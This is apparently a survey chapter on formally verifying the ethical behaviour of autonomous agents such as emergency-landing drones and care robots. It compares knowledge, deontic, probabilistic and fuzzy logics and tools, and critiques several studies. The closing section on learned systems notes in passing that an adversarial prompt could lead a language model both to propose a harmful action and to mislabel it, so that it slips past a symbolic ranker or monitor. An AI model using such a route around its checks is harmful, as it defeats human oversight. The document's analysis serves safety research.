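Juno changes the model when the context changes, but it keeps the same ethical theory. Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that the context should also affect how much weight each theory receives. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin that many people may need. A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin if the blockade continues, but the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether it will. Szabo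 and Modgil would therefore give less weight to the utilitarian verdict on saving the insulin, but keep the full weight of the verdict on saving the patient, which is reliable.

Such weights can lead to a result that looks irrational. Suppose a utilitarian theory scores action *a* at 10 and action *b* at 9, and a duty-based theory scores them at 2 and 1. Both theories prefer *a*. If the utilitarian theory has a weight of 0.1 for *a*, where its predictions are poor, and 0.5 for *b*, and the duty-based theory has the rest, the totals are

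*a*: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

*b*: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5

The agent chooses *b*. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to put *a* above *b* if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods for combining theories violates this principle once context affects the weights. They regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, not necessarily a defect. If an engineer tried to prove that an agent with such weights never selects an action when every theory prefers another, the model checker could return a counterexample even though the agent was working as designed.

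## Other logics for checking ethical behaviour

Most of the properties in the previous sections combine □ or ◇ with B. If a delivery drone has to land in a field because its battery is failing, an engineer can use these operators to prove that it never lands where it believes someone is standing. But these operators can't express that the drone knows the field is empty, that it ought to call for help if it hits somebody, or that the chance of hitting somebody is below one in a thousand. Other logics can, although most of the checks that use them are further removed from the program that would fly the drone.

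### Knowledge

MCMAS, a model checker for systems with several agents, has an operator K for knowledge. In an MCMAS model, each agent has a local state, and a global state combines the local states of all the agents and the environment. The drone can't tell two global states apart if its local state is the same in both. K(*drone*, *p*) is true if *p* is true in every reachable global state that the drone can't tell apart from the current one. This resembles possible-worlds belief, but the current state is always among the possibilities, so the drone can't know something false, although it can store a false belief.

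Suppose the drone stores the belief *clear* whenever its sensor reports nobody, and a failed sensor always reports nobody.

| Person in the field | Sensor | Report | B(*drone*, *clear*) | K(*drone*, *clear*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | works | nobody | true | false |
| no | failed | nobody | true | false |
| yes | works | person | false | false |
| yes | failed | nobody | true | false |

The sensor reports nobody in three of the four states, and in one of those three there is a person in the field. The drone therefore never knows that the field is clear, even when it is. If it lands whenever the sensor reports nobody, it satisfies □(*landing* → B(*drone*, *clear*)) but not □(*landing* → K(*drone*, *clear*)). Checking the property about knowledge exposes the dead sensor, which checking a property about beliefs cannot do.

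However, the engineer has to include sensor failure in the model. If it is left out, only two states remain, the drone knows the field is clear whenever the field is clear, and the second property holds. When sensor failure is included, the property is so strict that the drone could never land.

*Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (Qu and Veres, 2018) applies a similar standard while the robot is operating. If some of its perceptions are uncertain, the robot checks each possible action against every combination of them. In a safety-critical situation, it rejects an action that would break its rules in even one combination.

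### Teams of people and drones

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) describes the use of MCMAS on two teams searching a disaster area. The model has 11 agents: three drones, three bronze commanders who watch the video and can take manual control, two silver commanders who assign tasks, two planning agents and the environment. Its properties use the operators AG, "always, on every run", and AX, "in every possible next state". One of them, with the names shortened, is

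AG(*intruder_or_too_high* → AX *emergency_avoid*)

which means that if a drone detects an intruder or flies above its safe altitude, it starts its emergency behaviour in the next step.

Two properties concern knowledge. As the article explains them, the first is that whenever a drone is avoiding an emergency, its bronze commander knows that he can't request manual control. The second is that this is common knowledge in the team, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. AJPF's language can't express this because it doesn't allow one agent's beliefs to be about another's. The printed formulas don't quite match the explanation, because they link a request for manual control to the knowledge that it is allowed, and neither includes the emergency.

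Common knowledge is also easier to achieve in the model than over a radio link, because every agent can instantly observe every other agent's actions. The article acknowledges that this assumption may be unrealistic. The assumption matters most when a drone loses contact, one of the dilemmas in the case study.

A drone that has lost contact can keep waiting, crash in an empty field, or hit infrastructure, another aircraft, animals or people. The engineer assigns a utility to the consequence of each action. Under the utilitarian principle, the drone may take only an action with the highest utility. Under the do-no-harm principle, it may take any action whose utility is not negative. In another dilemma, the battery is almost empty and the drone can only crash into a full football stadium or climb into the path of a small passenger aircraft. If both consequences have negative utility, the do-no-harm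 principle permits neither action, much as double effect permitted the smart home no response to a fire.

The formulas for these dilemmas check that the model goes from each set of evaluated consequences to the matching set of permitted actions. They would probably still hold if the engineer had mistakenly reversed the utilities, so they don't prove that the drone protects people.

The article discusses one violated formula in detail. A failing drone can crash into its own team's hangar or a public car park, and the formula requires the silver commander to authorise the hangar. In the counterexample he refuses, which is one of the two answers the model allows, so the violation comes from a human decision and not a fault in the drone. A refusal sends the drone to the car park, and none of the printed formulas checks whether anyone is there.

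The model also includes a fairness condition, an assumption that excludes unrealistic runs. It requires two of the drones to keep returning to the state of moving towards a task. Unless the model lets a crashed drone start again, the condition excludes every run in which either of these drones crashes. Properties about what happens after a crash could then hold vacuously.

MCMAS took 9.5 seconds to check 31 formulas on a model with about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states. AJPF needed about three days for the 1.7 million states of the NAO robot's governor. AJPF was slower largely because it executes the agent's code and visits states individually, while MCMAS handles large sets of states at once using binary decision diagrams, which Qu and Veres describe as a compact way to represent Boolean formulas.

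To use MCMAS, an engineer has to describe the system in its input language. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, warns that engineers usually do such remodelling at least partly by hand. This work takes considerable expertise, and nothing guarantees that the new model matches the original system. The 31 results therefore apply to a design, which a programmer could still implement wrongly.

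### Obligation and permission

Deontic logic describes what a drone ought to do, whereas temporal logic describes what it does. O*φ* means that *φ* is obligatory, P*φ* that it is permitted, and F*φ* that it is forbidden, which is the same as O¬*φ*. If the drone hits someone, □¬*hit* is false, but O¬*hit* can still be true because people and machines can violate their obligations. An engineer can then add that a drone that has hit someone ought to call for help. With □ and ◇ alone, the engineer can require the call but can't express that the collision was wrong.

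Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, propose that a robot should take an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible. People would choose the deontic logic used in the proof, and that choice would set the ethical code. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, summarise one logic that Bringsjord's group implemented in the theorem prover Athena. This logic formalises the philosopher John Horty's utilitarian account of what agents ought to do.

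In Horty's account, roughly, one option beats another if its outcome is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and sometimes better. An agent ought to ensure something if every unbeaten option ensures it. Suppose a drone can land in the north or south corner of a field, and a walker near the south corner may stay there or run. If the drone lands in the north corner, nobody gets hurt either way. If it lands in the south corner, it hits the walker if she runs. The drone therefore ought to land in the north corner, even if it believes that she will stay.

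A proof also records the reasons for an action, and Costantini notes that logical proofs are easy to turn into explanations in ordinary language. But a drone that may act only on a proof must do nothing if it can't find one in time, which is unsafe when its battery is empty. Like Arkin's governor, this rule suits a machine that can safely do nothing.

Deontic logic can also be combined with model checking. *Formal Raising* describes a 2026 study by Ghosh and Smith that classifies each action in a model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then checks temporal properties. Their case study involves a drone, and the method allows for changes of context and several agents.

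### Moral rules as proof obligations

Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, start from rules that an agent can't always obey at the same time. A moral rule limits the values of a variable in a given context. An ethical rule ranks the moral rules, and the ranking can depend on the situation. One of their examples is a car on an icy motorway, where caution requires a speed of at most 30 km/h and respect for other drivers requires at least 80 km/h.

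For the drone, suppose one moral rule requires an altitude of at least 60 metres over people, and another allows at most 45 metres near an airfield. The ethical rule puts people first. Mermet and Simon's method turns the three rules into properties that must always hold:

- if there are people below, the altitude is at least 60 metres;
- if there are no people below and an airfield is near, the altitude is at most 45 metres;
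- if there are people below and an airfield is near, the altitude satisfies both rules, provided that some altitude does.

With these numbers, no altitude satisfies both rules, so the third property requires nothing. If the airfield limit were 90 metres, the drone would have to fly between 60 and 90 metres.

The resulting properties are ordinary "always" properties, with no operator for obligation or priority. They are written in first-order logic, so they can cover variables with infinitely many values. However, the method does not distinguish smaller violations from larger ones. Once the rule about people overrides the 45-metre limit, a drone near the airfield satisfies the properties whether it is at 60 metres or 200.

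Mermet and Simon prove such properties with their own method, GDT4MAS. The developer describes an agent as a tree of goals with a plan for each goal. The method then generates proof obligations, small formulas that together imply that the agent always maintains its required properties. A general theorem prover can check each one separately.

Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, work through a longer case. Agent C has to tell A and B why it can't attend a meeting. It should avoid hurting either of them and should be honest, and respect ranks above honesty. There are four possible reasons:

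1. C has a date with A's wife.
2. C is ill.
3. A organises meetings badly.
4. C had an accident in a car that B lent it.

The first and third reasons would hurt A, and the fourth would hurt B. Under the derived properties, C may lie to A only if the true reason is the first or the third. If C is ill, it has to say so.

Bonnet and colleagues print the properties for C's answer to A and leave the similar ones for B to the reader. The date with A's wife is not on the list of reasons that hurt B, so the properties for B require C to tell B the truth about it. An agent proved correct would therefore spare A's feelings but tell A's colleague B about the date. B might repeat this to A, which the method can't take into account because it constrains each answer separately. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only separate constraints on variables. They say that cases such as a car whose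 safe speed on ice depends on its steering angle would need an extension.

The article derives the properties that an ethical agent must satisfy, but it doesn't report running a prover on an agent's code, so it gives no example of an agent that satisfies them.

### The human cost of unbounded proofs

Deductive proof can cover every possible altitude, speed and position of the drone, but it often requires human interaction, which Costantini lists as a limitation of theorem proving.

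Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the drone always stays at least 30 metres from people. The usual method is to show that the property is true at the start and that each step preserves it. But a fast drone 31 metres from someone may not stop in time, so the second part fails even if the drone's program always brakes early enough. The engineer needs a stronger property that each step does preserve, such as a distance of at least 30 metres plus the braking distance. If people can move, the engineer must also assume a maximum running speed and revise the property again.

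The engineer can't necessarily tell from the prover's output which of these repairs is needed, or whether the drone itself is at fault. First-order logic is only semi-decidable, which means that a complete search will eventually find a proof if a formula follows from the axioms but may never end if it doesn't. A person has to investigate a failed proof because, as Mermet and Simon point out, it may mean that the agent breaks the rule or only that the prover could not find a proof.

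### Probability and degree

If knowledge is too much to ask of a drone with an imperfect sensor, an engineer can set a limit on the risk instead. In a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM, the property

P≤0.001 [◇*hit*]

means that the probability of the drone ever hitting someone is at most 0.001. Suppose there is a person in the field on 2 per cent of landings, and the sensor misses 5 per cent of people. The probability of landing on someone is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so a single landing just satisfies the property. Over 100 independent landings, the probability rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The engineer therefore has to decide whether the limit applies to one landing or to the drone's working life. The answer is also only as good as the estimates for the sensor and the field.

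Fuzzy logic deals with vague terms. A drone 40 metres from a crowd might be "close to people" to degree 0.6, which means that the distance fits the description fairly well. The degree is not a probability, since the distance is known exactly.

Dyoub and Lisi use fuzzy rules for a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, and from these judges the risk of physical harm as low, medium or high. It accepts her refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is medium, and tries again at once if the risk is high. Each rule has a certainty factor between 0 and 1. The degree of a conclusion is the lowest degree among the rule's conditions, multiplied by this factor.

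To check the rules, Dyoub and Lisi convert them into a Petri net, a graph in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions. They then look for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. The original rules passed this check, but comparison with a reference model to be drawn up with medical experts showed that they ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Dyoub and Lisi added these consequences and tested the revised rules on two cases:

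- The illness is severe to degree 0.9, and the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The reference model requires "high risk" to exceed 0.7. The rules give 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which passes.
- The illness is of medium severity to degree 0.9, her mental condition is good to degree 0.8, and the long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8. The reference model requires "try again later" to exceed 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which fails.

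The second calculation leaves out a step. 0.64 is the degree of "low risk", and a further rule with a certainty factor of 0.8 derives the action from it. By the paper's method, the result is therefore 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512. Even if every condition were true to degree 1, the two factors would limit the result to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. No patient could pass this test, so the experts would have to change the certainty factors or the threshold.

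Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the module that assesses risk and were still working on the rest of the system. Their checks cover the rules and two sample cases, but not what a robot does over time, such as whether it would keep pressing a patient who has already refused ten times.

### Constraint solving

Z3 is a solver that looks for values that make a set of formulas true, or shows that there are none. Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* to check rules for systems that infer people's mental health from their financial data. The rules forbid collecting or using data without valid consent, and collecting identifying details that the research doesn't need. Another rule concerns fairness. The researchers also propose an ethical agent that would supervise such systems and count as ethical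 only if all of them follow the rules.

Z3 found the rules consistent, but almost nothing happens in the example it produced: no system collects or uses data, nobody withdraws consent, and the agent supervises nothing. Adedeji and colleagues recognise that this example satisfies the rules only vacuously. They therefore used Z3 to test six violations, such as using data without consent, and each contradicted the rules. A positive test confirmed that the rules permit data collection when all the requirements are met.

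The six results are weaker evidence than they may seem. If a rule forbids *p* and *q* together, any scenario that contains both contradicts it, whatever a real system does. The check would be informative about a drone only if the formulas also described how its program chooses a landing site. Z3 could then look for a situation in which the program breaks a rule. Adedeji and colleagues did not test a real system or use real data, and their ethical agent is only a concept. They also gave Z3 the obligations as plain constraints, which removes the main advantage of deontic logic, that an obligation can be violated and still apply.

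More positive tests might have exposed problems in the rules. As printed, they make consent permanently invalid once a participant withdraws, so she can never rejoin the study. The fairness rule requires a system to avoid discrimination if it is responsible, but no rule requires it to be responsible. A system that discriminates could therefore satisfy all the rules, and its supervisor could still count as ethical.

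### Formal Raising

The October 2026 proposal *Formal Raising* would use explicit ethical properties throughout an AI model's development, as well as to check the model afterwards. A formal reasoner would assess the model's candidate actions, and its results would become training examples, feedback or questions for a human teacher.

The implemented part is a small C program. It represents each action as a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the action endangers life or discloses private information. Each property has a priority, and the program compares actions by the same rule as the aircraft agent's plan order. Unlike that agent, it also has hard rules, and an action that breaks one loses to any action that breaks none. If two actions violate equally many properties at every priority level, the program reports that it can't decide.

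In the paper's main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Protection of life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so the program ranks lying above telling the truth, without needing a rule that allows lying to attackers. Similarly, a drone might have to film private gardens to find an empty place to land. Privacy has priority 40, so the program would rank filming above a blind landing that endangers someone.

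The paper works through five such examples, each with facts supplied by hand. One compares an assistant that manipulates a user with one that presents the facts, but the printed code has no entry for manipulation. The program would still rank the honest assistant higher if the manipulation also counts as a violation of autonomy, which the code does include. The program was not checked with a model checker or theorem prover, so the examples show how the ranking works but do not prove that it is right for every set of actions.

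Requirements about time in *Formal Raising* are still at the design stage. The paper suggests adapting PSL, a hardware specification language. One sample formula is meant to require assistance within two steps of detecting a threat to life, but it uses the operator `next_a`, which in standard PSL requires assistance at every step in that window. The related operator `next_e` requires it at at least one step. The paper also only outlines the training loop. It offers a readable way to rank actions and a plan for using it, but no evidence that the plan produces a better-behaved model.

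| Logic | What it can say about the drone | Tool | What was verified | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge with branching time | It lands only if it knows the field is clear. | MCMAS | 31 formulas checked on a model of two drone teams, with at least one violation | The model is handwritten, and knowledge depends on which faults it includes. |
| Deontic logic | It ought not to hit anyone, and ought to call for help if it does. | Athena | Proofs about what agents ought to do | An agent that finds no proof may not act. |
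| First-order rules with priorities | It stays above 60 metres over people, even near an airfield. | GDT4MAS | Properties derived for small examples, with no reported proof of an agent | Proofs may need human help, and a failed proof is ambiguous. |
| Probabilistic temporal logic | The chance of hitting someone is at most 0.001. | PRISM | The risk of a fall in the robot grid model | The result depends on estimated probabilities. |
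| Fuzzy rules | It is close to people to degree 0.6. | Petri nets | The structure of a care robot's rules; one of two test cases passed | Degrees and thresholds are hard to justify. |
| Deontic rules as constraints | No permitted situation includes a forbidden landing. | Z3 | Consistency, six excluded violations and one permitted case | The check covers the rules, not a system that follows them. |
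| Prioritised violations (*Formal Raising*) | Filming a garden is better than endangering a person. | C program | Nothing formally; five worked examples | People supply the facts, and the temporal layer and training loop are only outlines. |

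## What a proof about beliefs leaves open

Suppose an unmanned aircraft's engine stops, and it can glide either to a field where a family is having a picnic or to an empty road beside a power line. The designers claim that the aircraft will not needlessly endanger people. They have used AJPF to prove that if the agent selects a plan it believes endangers people, it also believes every untried plan does. This proof supports the claim only under several assumptions about the world, the policy and the tools, any of which can fail while the proof remains valid.

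### From the picnic to the proof

The aircraft's camera has to detect the family. If low sun blinds it, the agent believes the field is empty and lands there without violating any property about its beliefs. The usual remedy is a second sensor, such as a thermal camera. If each camera misses 5 per cent of people and their errors are independent, both miss the same person 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05²). But trees could hide the family from both cameras at once, so the true figure may be much closer to 5 per cent.

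The agent can also monitor its sensors. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose giving it a description of how each component should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can infer a fault, notify the operator and rely on other sensors. A sensor that has lost its calibration is harder to detect, because it may send wrong data at the expected rate. If a camera is working properly but fails to detect a family, neither its reporting rate nor its calibration will reveal the error.

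Once the agent knows about the family, the planner still has to mark the field as dangerous to people. Suppose the planner checks for people only around the touchdown point, and the family is sitting 150 metres further on, where the aircraft will still be rolling. The planner marks the landing as harmless, and the agent, reasoning correctly from that mark, ranks the field above the road. An engineer could verify the planner separately, for instance by proving that it marks every route that passes within a set distance of a detected person. The distance depends on wind, slope and wet grass, so this proof needs its own assumptions. A more cautious design would mark every plan as dangerous to people unless the planner had evidence that it was safe. This would prevent missing marks, but in poor visibility every plan might be marked dangerous, and the agent could no longer use the marks to choose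 between the field and the road.

The policy then has to rank harm to people as worse than harm to power lines. Reversed ranks, like those in the brake-failure listing, would send the aircraft to the field. Ordinary language makes this mistake easy. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) summarises a German transport ministry proposal for cars as stipulating that "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury". The ministry presumably meant that a car should damage property rather than injure someone. A programmer who took "precedence" to mean a higher rank would write the opposite policy.

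Scenario properties can expose such errors, and so could a test that Luckcuck and colleagues propose for their inspection rover, in which an inspector asks the agent why it can't do something unsafe. The agent would evaluate the instruction without carrying it out and report what prevents it. If an inspector asked the aircraft why it couldn't land beside the family, and nothing prevented it, the policy or the planner would need correcting. Both methods cover only the situations that somebody thinks to check.

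The verification also has to cover the situation the agent actually meets. Suppose the verification environment decides at the start of each run which sites have people, and keeps this fixed. No run then includes picnickers who arrive during the descent, so AJPF cannot reveal that the agent never looks again after choosing a site. Dennis and colleagues warn that assumptions can lie so deep in an executable model of the world that even the modellers may not be aware of them.

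Bremner and colleagues describe a method that makes the assumptions explicit. Engineers write them once, in a notation called trace expressions, and software converts them into both the verification environment and a monitor that runs after deployment. If somebody enters the field during the descent, the monitor can report that an assumption has failed and that the aircraft is in an "unverified" state. Something else must decide what the aircraft does next, and the monitor can't react to people the sensors miss.

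Even with the right inputs, the formula may not match what the public understands by "needlessly endanger". A misplaced □ can leave a formula with almost nothing to check, as in the robot grid example. Timing can cause a less obvious mismatch. Suppose the aircraft ran out of fuel ten minutes after flying past an airfield. The agent compares harms only once its ordinary plans have failed, so it could choose the least harmful site and satisfy every property, although the emergency was avoidable. The danger would also be needless if the planner didn't know about a disused runway nearby.

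Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating properties into natural language, so that people without formal training can compare them with the requirements. This helps only if the translation keeps awkward details such as "among the plans that the agent has not yet tried". Translating ordinary language into logic is harder. Fisher and colleagues, in their 2020 framework for certification, considered it not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check.

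The last assumption is that the software behind the proof works. AJPF evaluates beliefs with the agent's own interpreter, so a bug there affects both the program and the check of the property. Suppose a bug makes the agent believe that every untried plan endangers people when the road is in fact safe. If the agent then chose the field, it would satisfy the property because of the bug. Exporting the model to SPIN would not help, since AJPF would already have labelled the states with the wrong belief. Engineers might expose the bug by running the same agent on a second, independently written interpreter and comparing the results. However, two teams can misread a language definition in the same way, and the comparison covers only the runs the engineers try.

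### The argument for checking reasons

The Liverpool group does not claim to prove that an aircraft is harmless. Bremner and colleagues concede that nobody can show an agent always does the right thing in a highly unpredictable world, "but we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons".

*Verifying autonomous systems* gives two arguments for this approach. One is that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. The other is that people judge each other similarly, regarding someone as behaving safely if that person takes all the available information into account and competently makes the safest decision they consider possible. By this standard, an agent that lands on a family is "innocent" if it could not detect them, but not if it knew about them and had a better option. According to the article, this difference matters to the public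 because few safeguards could protect people from a machine that does harm deliberately.

The comparison with people leaves out part of how they judge each other, because they also ask what somebody should have known. A pilot who lands in a field without looking is not innocent just because she believed it was empty. Similarly, an agent that never requests a camera image never acquires the belief that people are there. An engineer can narrow this gap with a property such as

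□(B(*uav*, *landing_at(field)*) → B(*uav*, *surveyed(field)*))

which means that whenever the agent believes it is landing in the field, it believes it has surveyed the field. The check then covers whether the agent gathers information as well as how it uses it, but not how good the survey was.

An agent acting for the right reasons must also base its choice on its beliefs, rather than make one that happens to fit them. The 2013 intruder check kept the annotations fixed, so a program that ignored them and always tried the plans in the right order would have passed. To show that the annotations determine the choice, the checker has to vary them and test whether the choice changes accordingly, as the later check with anonymous plans did. A log from a single flight cannot show this because it records only one set of annotations.

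### When this is enough for certification

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher and colleagues stress that certification is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A certificate means that a system legally counts as "safe enough" and that its remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not guarantee that the system is safe. It therefore matters how much of the risk lies in the decisions that the proof covers.

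If an agent replaces a human operator and everything else stays the same, most of the uncertainty about the system's behaviour may lie in the agent's decisions. Dennis and colleagues say that in many of the systems they study, engineers already trust the control system and mainly want to know whether the agent decides as a human operator would. For example, a regulator may have already approved an aircraft's autopilot and fuel gauge, and a program then decides when to divert the aircraft. The program has few inputs, and engineers know how reliable they are.

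Finding people in fields is different, because a human pilot did the looking as well as the deciding. If software replaces her, somebody has to certify its ability to see, and the proof about decisions contributes nothing to that. Some rough numbers show how much this can matter. Fisher and colleagues cite a typical aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Suppose that:

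- the aircraft makes an emergency landing once every 100,000 flight hours;
- there are people at the site that would otherwise be best in one of ten such landings;
- the camera misses them one time in a hundred.

The aircraft would then land where there are people at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. If the regulator treated such a landing as catastrophic, the rate would be ten times the limit, even if the agent never chose wrongly. A better camera could lower the rate, but a more thorough proof about the agent could not.

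Charisi and colleagues describe the safety standard for aircraft autopilots, which counts accidents per mile flown, as the current gold standard. Such a measure counts an innocent accident the same as a deliberate one. They suggest that an assessment should perhaps also consider how severe the damage is and how many people it affects.

The reasons for an action matter to a regulator when the same behaviour can have different causes. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have a false belief about the limit, or believe that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. In the first case the manufacturer needs to correct the car's information, and in the second the regulator needs to examine the car's policy. The example also shows that ethical and legal requirements can conflict. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law at the time did not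 allow drivers to break the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, because nobody should endanger one person to save another. A proof that the car speeds only to save lives would not show that it obeys such a law.

After an accident, investigators need to know what the agent believed. Bremner and colleagues' robot logs its beliefs, the rule it used and the results of each comparison, and timestamps each entry. Such a log can help investigators tell whether the sensors or the agent's choice was at fault, provided they can read it. Bremner and colleagues note that companies whose partly autonomous cars record data have so far let only their own experts see it.

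Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most existing standards covered autonomy little, if at all, so regulators could get little help from them in weighing a proof about a system's decisions.

### Monitoring after approval

Sensors age and people build houses in empty fields, but Fisher and colleagues say that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that will not change during the system's life. They propose "self-certification", in which the system keeps one model of its own components and another of the limits within which the regulator approved it. By comparing them, the system can detect that it has left these limits or is about to, and that its certificate might therefore no longer apply. It would not issue itself a new one. If a bird strike damaged the thermal camera, for example, the aircraft could abandon its mission and return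 to base before it had to look for a landing site.

Costantini's *Self-checking Logical Agents* gives further reasons for checking an agent while it runs. Designers usually cannot foresee the order in which events will reach the agent, there may be too many combinations to check beforehand, and an agent that learns may encounter kinds of event they did not list. In her framework, the agent regularly checks temporal rules about its own behaviour. Each rule can include a repair to carry out if the agent finds a violation.

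Costantini's logic adds explicit time limits to operators such as "eventually". A run-time monitor needs these limits because it can check only the run so far. It can never report a violation of "the aircraft eventually lands", since the aircraft might still land later. If the rule is to land within 600 steps, the monitor can report a violation once 600 steps have passed without a landing.

A monitor for "the aircraft never hits anyone" can report a violation only after the collision. Monitoring an assumption, such as "nobody enters the field during the descent", gives an earlier warning, and the aircraft may still have enough height to turn towards the road.

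A repair that changes the agent's rules can undermine earlier proofs, because the aircraft is then running a program that nobody has verified. The results still apply if the repair only switches to a plan that AJPF included in the original check.

### Rule-following and dilemmas

A philosophical objection is that these checks verify rule-following, not ethical reasoning. If a programmer replaced *concern(people)* with *concern(c3)* everywhere in the agent, the planner and the properties, AJPF would return the same results, because the proof doesn't depend on the label referring to people. The planner connects the label to people by attaching it to plans that might hurt somebody.

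This matters when a situation falls outside the rules. Suppose the policy treats a barn as property. A human pilot would wonder whether someone was working inside, but the agent would account for that possibility only if a programmer had anticipated it. Charisi and colleagues note that moral philosophy assumes that people have this kind of common sense, while a machine has only what people program into it. They cite the "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake.

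Dennis and Fisher accept that their systems are not full moral agents and conclude that developers or deployers must ensure that the reasoning is ethical. On this view, the objection is correct about the agent but barely weakens the proof. An engineer who wants to know whether a program carries out people's judgements does not need the program to understand them. But the "right reasons" are then the designers' reasons. Bremner and colleagues make the related point that ethical theories that evaluate the motives behind actions are difficult to apply to machines, because somebody would have to attribute the correct mental states to the machines.

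Dilemmas raise a different problem, because people may not agree on any judgement for the program to carry out. Suppose the road is blocked and the only two sites have one person each, a child at one and a pensioner at the other. Any scenario property that names the right site will be controversial, but an engineer can still check narrower requirements, such as the German proposal to forbid classifying people by age or size. A formula for this requirement would have to compare two runs that differ only in the person's age, but AJPF's properties apply to one run at a time. A simpler approach is to show that the agent never stores a belief about anyone's age. Age could then affect the choice only through the planner's annotations, which the engineer would have to check separately.

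If the policy ranks two options equally, *Formal Raising* recommends reporting the tie, because breaking it arbitrarily would give a false impression of ethical certainty. A person could then decide or add another property. An aircraft gliding towards the ground cannot wait for a person to do this, so it needs a tie-breaker. Model checking can show that the aircraft always applies the tie-breaker its designers chose, but not that their choice was justified. Charisi and colleagues observe that selecting specific principles for a machine means settling long-standing philosophical disputes ad hoc.

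### The older dispute over program verification

Some objections apply to any proof about a program, whether or not it concerns ethics. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work. Proofs about programs, they argued, do not earn the same trust because they are so long and tedious that hardly anyone reads them.

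A successful model check is open to this objection too, because the result is usually only a report that the checker found no violation. A patient reader could work through the 54 states of the aircraft check, but nobody will work through the 1.7 million states of the NAO robot's governor. People can, however, read the policy, the properties and the checker's code, which are much shorter, and they can use the same checker on many other programs. This reading is worthwhile because several published formulas in this field do not match the explanations next to them.

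James Fetzer raised an objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that holds no matter how many people read the proof. A proof is about a program as an abstract object, but a computer is a physical device, and only experience can show whether it behaves as the proof assumes. For example, radiation could flip one bit in the aircraft's memory and change the rank for harming people from 4 to 0 (100 to 000 in binary). The proof would still be valid for the program as written, but the aircraft would land in the field. Engineers can reduce this risk with error-correcting memory or by using the majority output of several computers, though the evidence that these methods work comes partly from physical tests.

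Fetzer's argument rules out a purely mathematical guarantee about any flight. It applies equally to the calculations for a bridge, which engineers find useful even though they also have to test the steel. Dennis and colleagues already limit their guarantees to the system's decisions and exclude the effects of those decisions outside the system. Fetzer's argument means that even these guarantees need qualifying, because a decision during a flight is itself a physical event in a computer.

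### Learned systems

A neural network or language model has no belief base, so the belief operator B has nothing to refer to. A language model may output "the field is clear", but its next action need not depend on that sentence. The properties an engineer can still prove depend on which part of the system is learned.

| Learned part | What can still be proved | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier that supplies beliefs to a BDI agent | The agent chooses correctly, given its beliefs. | Whether the classifier recognises people |
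| Ethical rules learned from examples and stored explicitly | The agent follows these rules. | Whether the rules are right |
| Language model that proposes actions to a symbolic ranker | The ranker selects the best proposal, given its labels. | Whether the labels are right and a good proposal is among them |
| Language model with a separate BDI safety monitor | The monitor intervenes when it believes that a limit has been crossed. | Whether it notices in time and can stop the action |
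| Network that makes the whole decision | Nothing about stored beliefs | Almost everything, apart from what tests and statistics can show |

Luckcuck and colleagues propose the first arrangement for their rover, and the earlier proofs about choices carry over to it unchanged. But Charisi and colleagues argue that learned components are hard to certify even when they only do low-level jobs, because nobody can be sure they will produce the right result. An aircraft with a verified agent and a learned camera system therefore still has the perception problem described above.

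Dennis and Fisher say that existing verification techniques apply to explicit rules that a system learns. They think that formally verifying purely learned ethical behaviour may be beyond current methods, and note that any probabilistic results would rest on strong assumptions. Engineers can still test such systems, but they need to know which properties to test for. Training a system also still involves choosing an ethical theory. Charisi and colleagues point out that designers have already made such a choice when they train a system on the consequences of actions and not on the agent's motives.

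*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes the third arrangement for language models. The symbolic ranker uses facts such as whether an action manipulates somebody, which another part of the system has to derive from a conversation. The paper acknowledges that if this earlier step classifies manipulation as harmless, the ranker's decision can be formally correct and still inappropriate. If the same language model both proposed and labelled actions, an adversarial prompt that led it to suggest a harmful action might also lead it to mislabel that action. A separate labeller would make this less likely, but it would also need testing.

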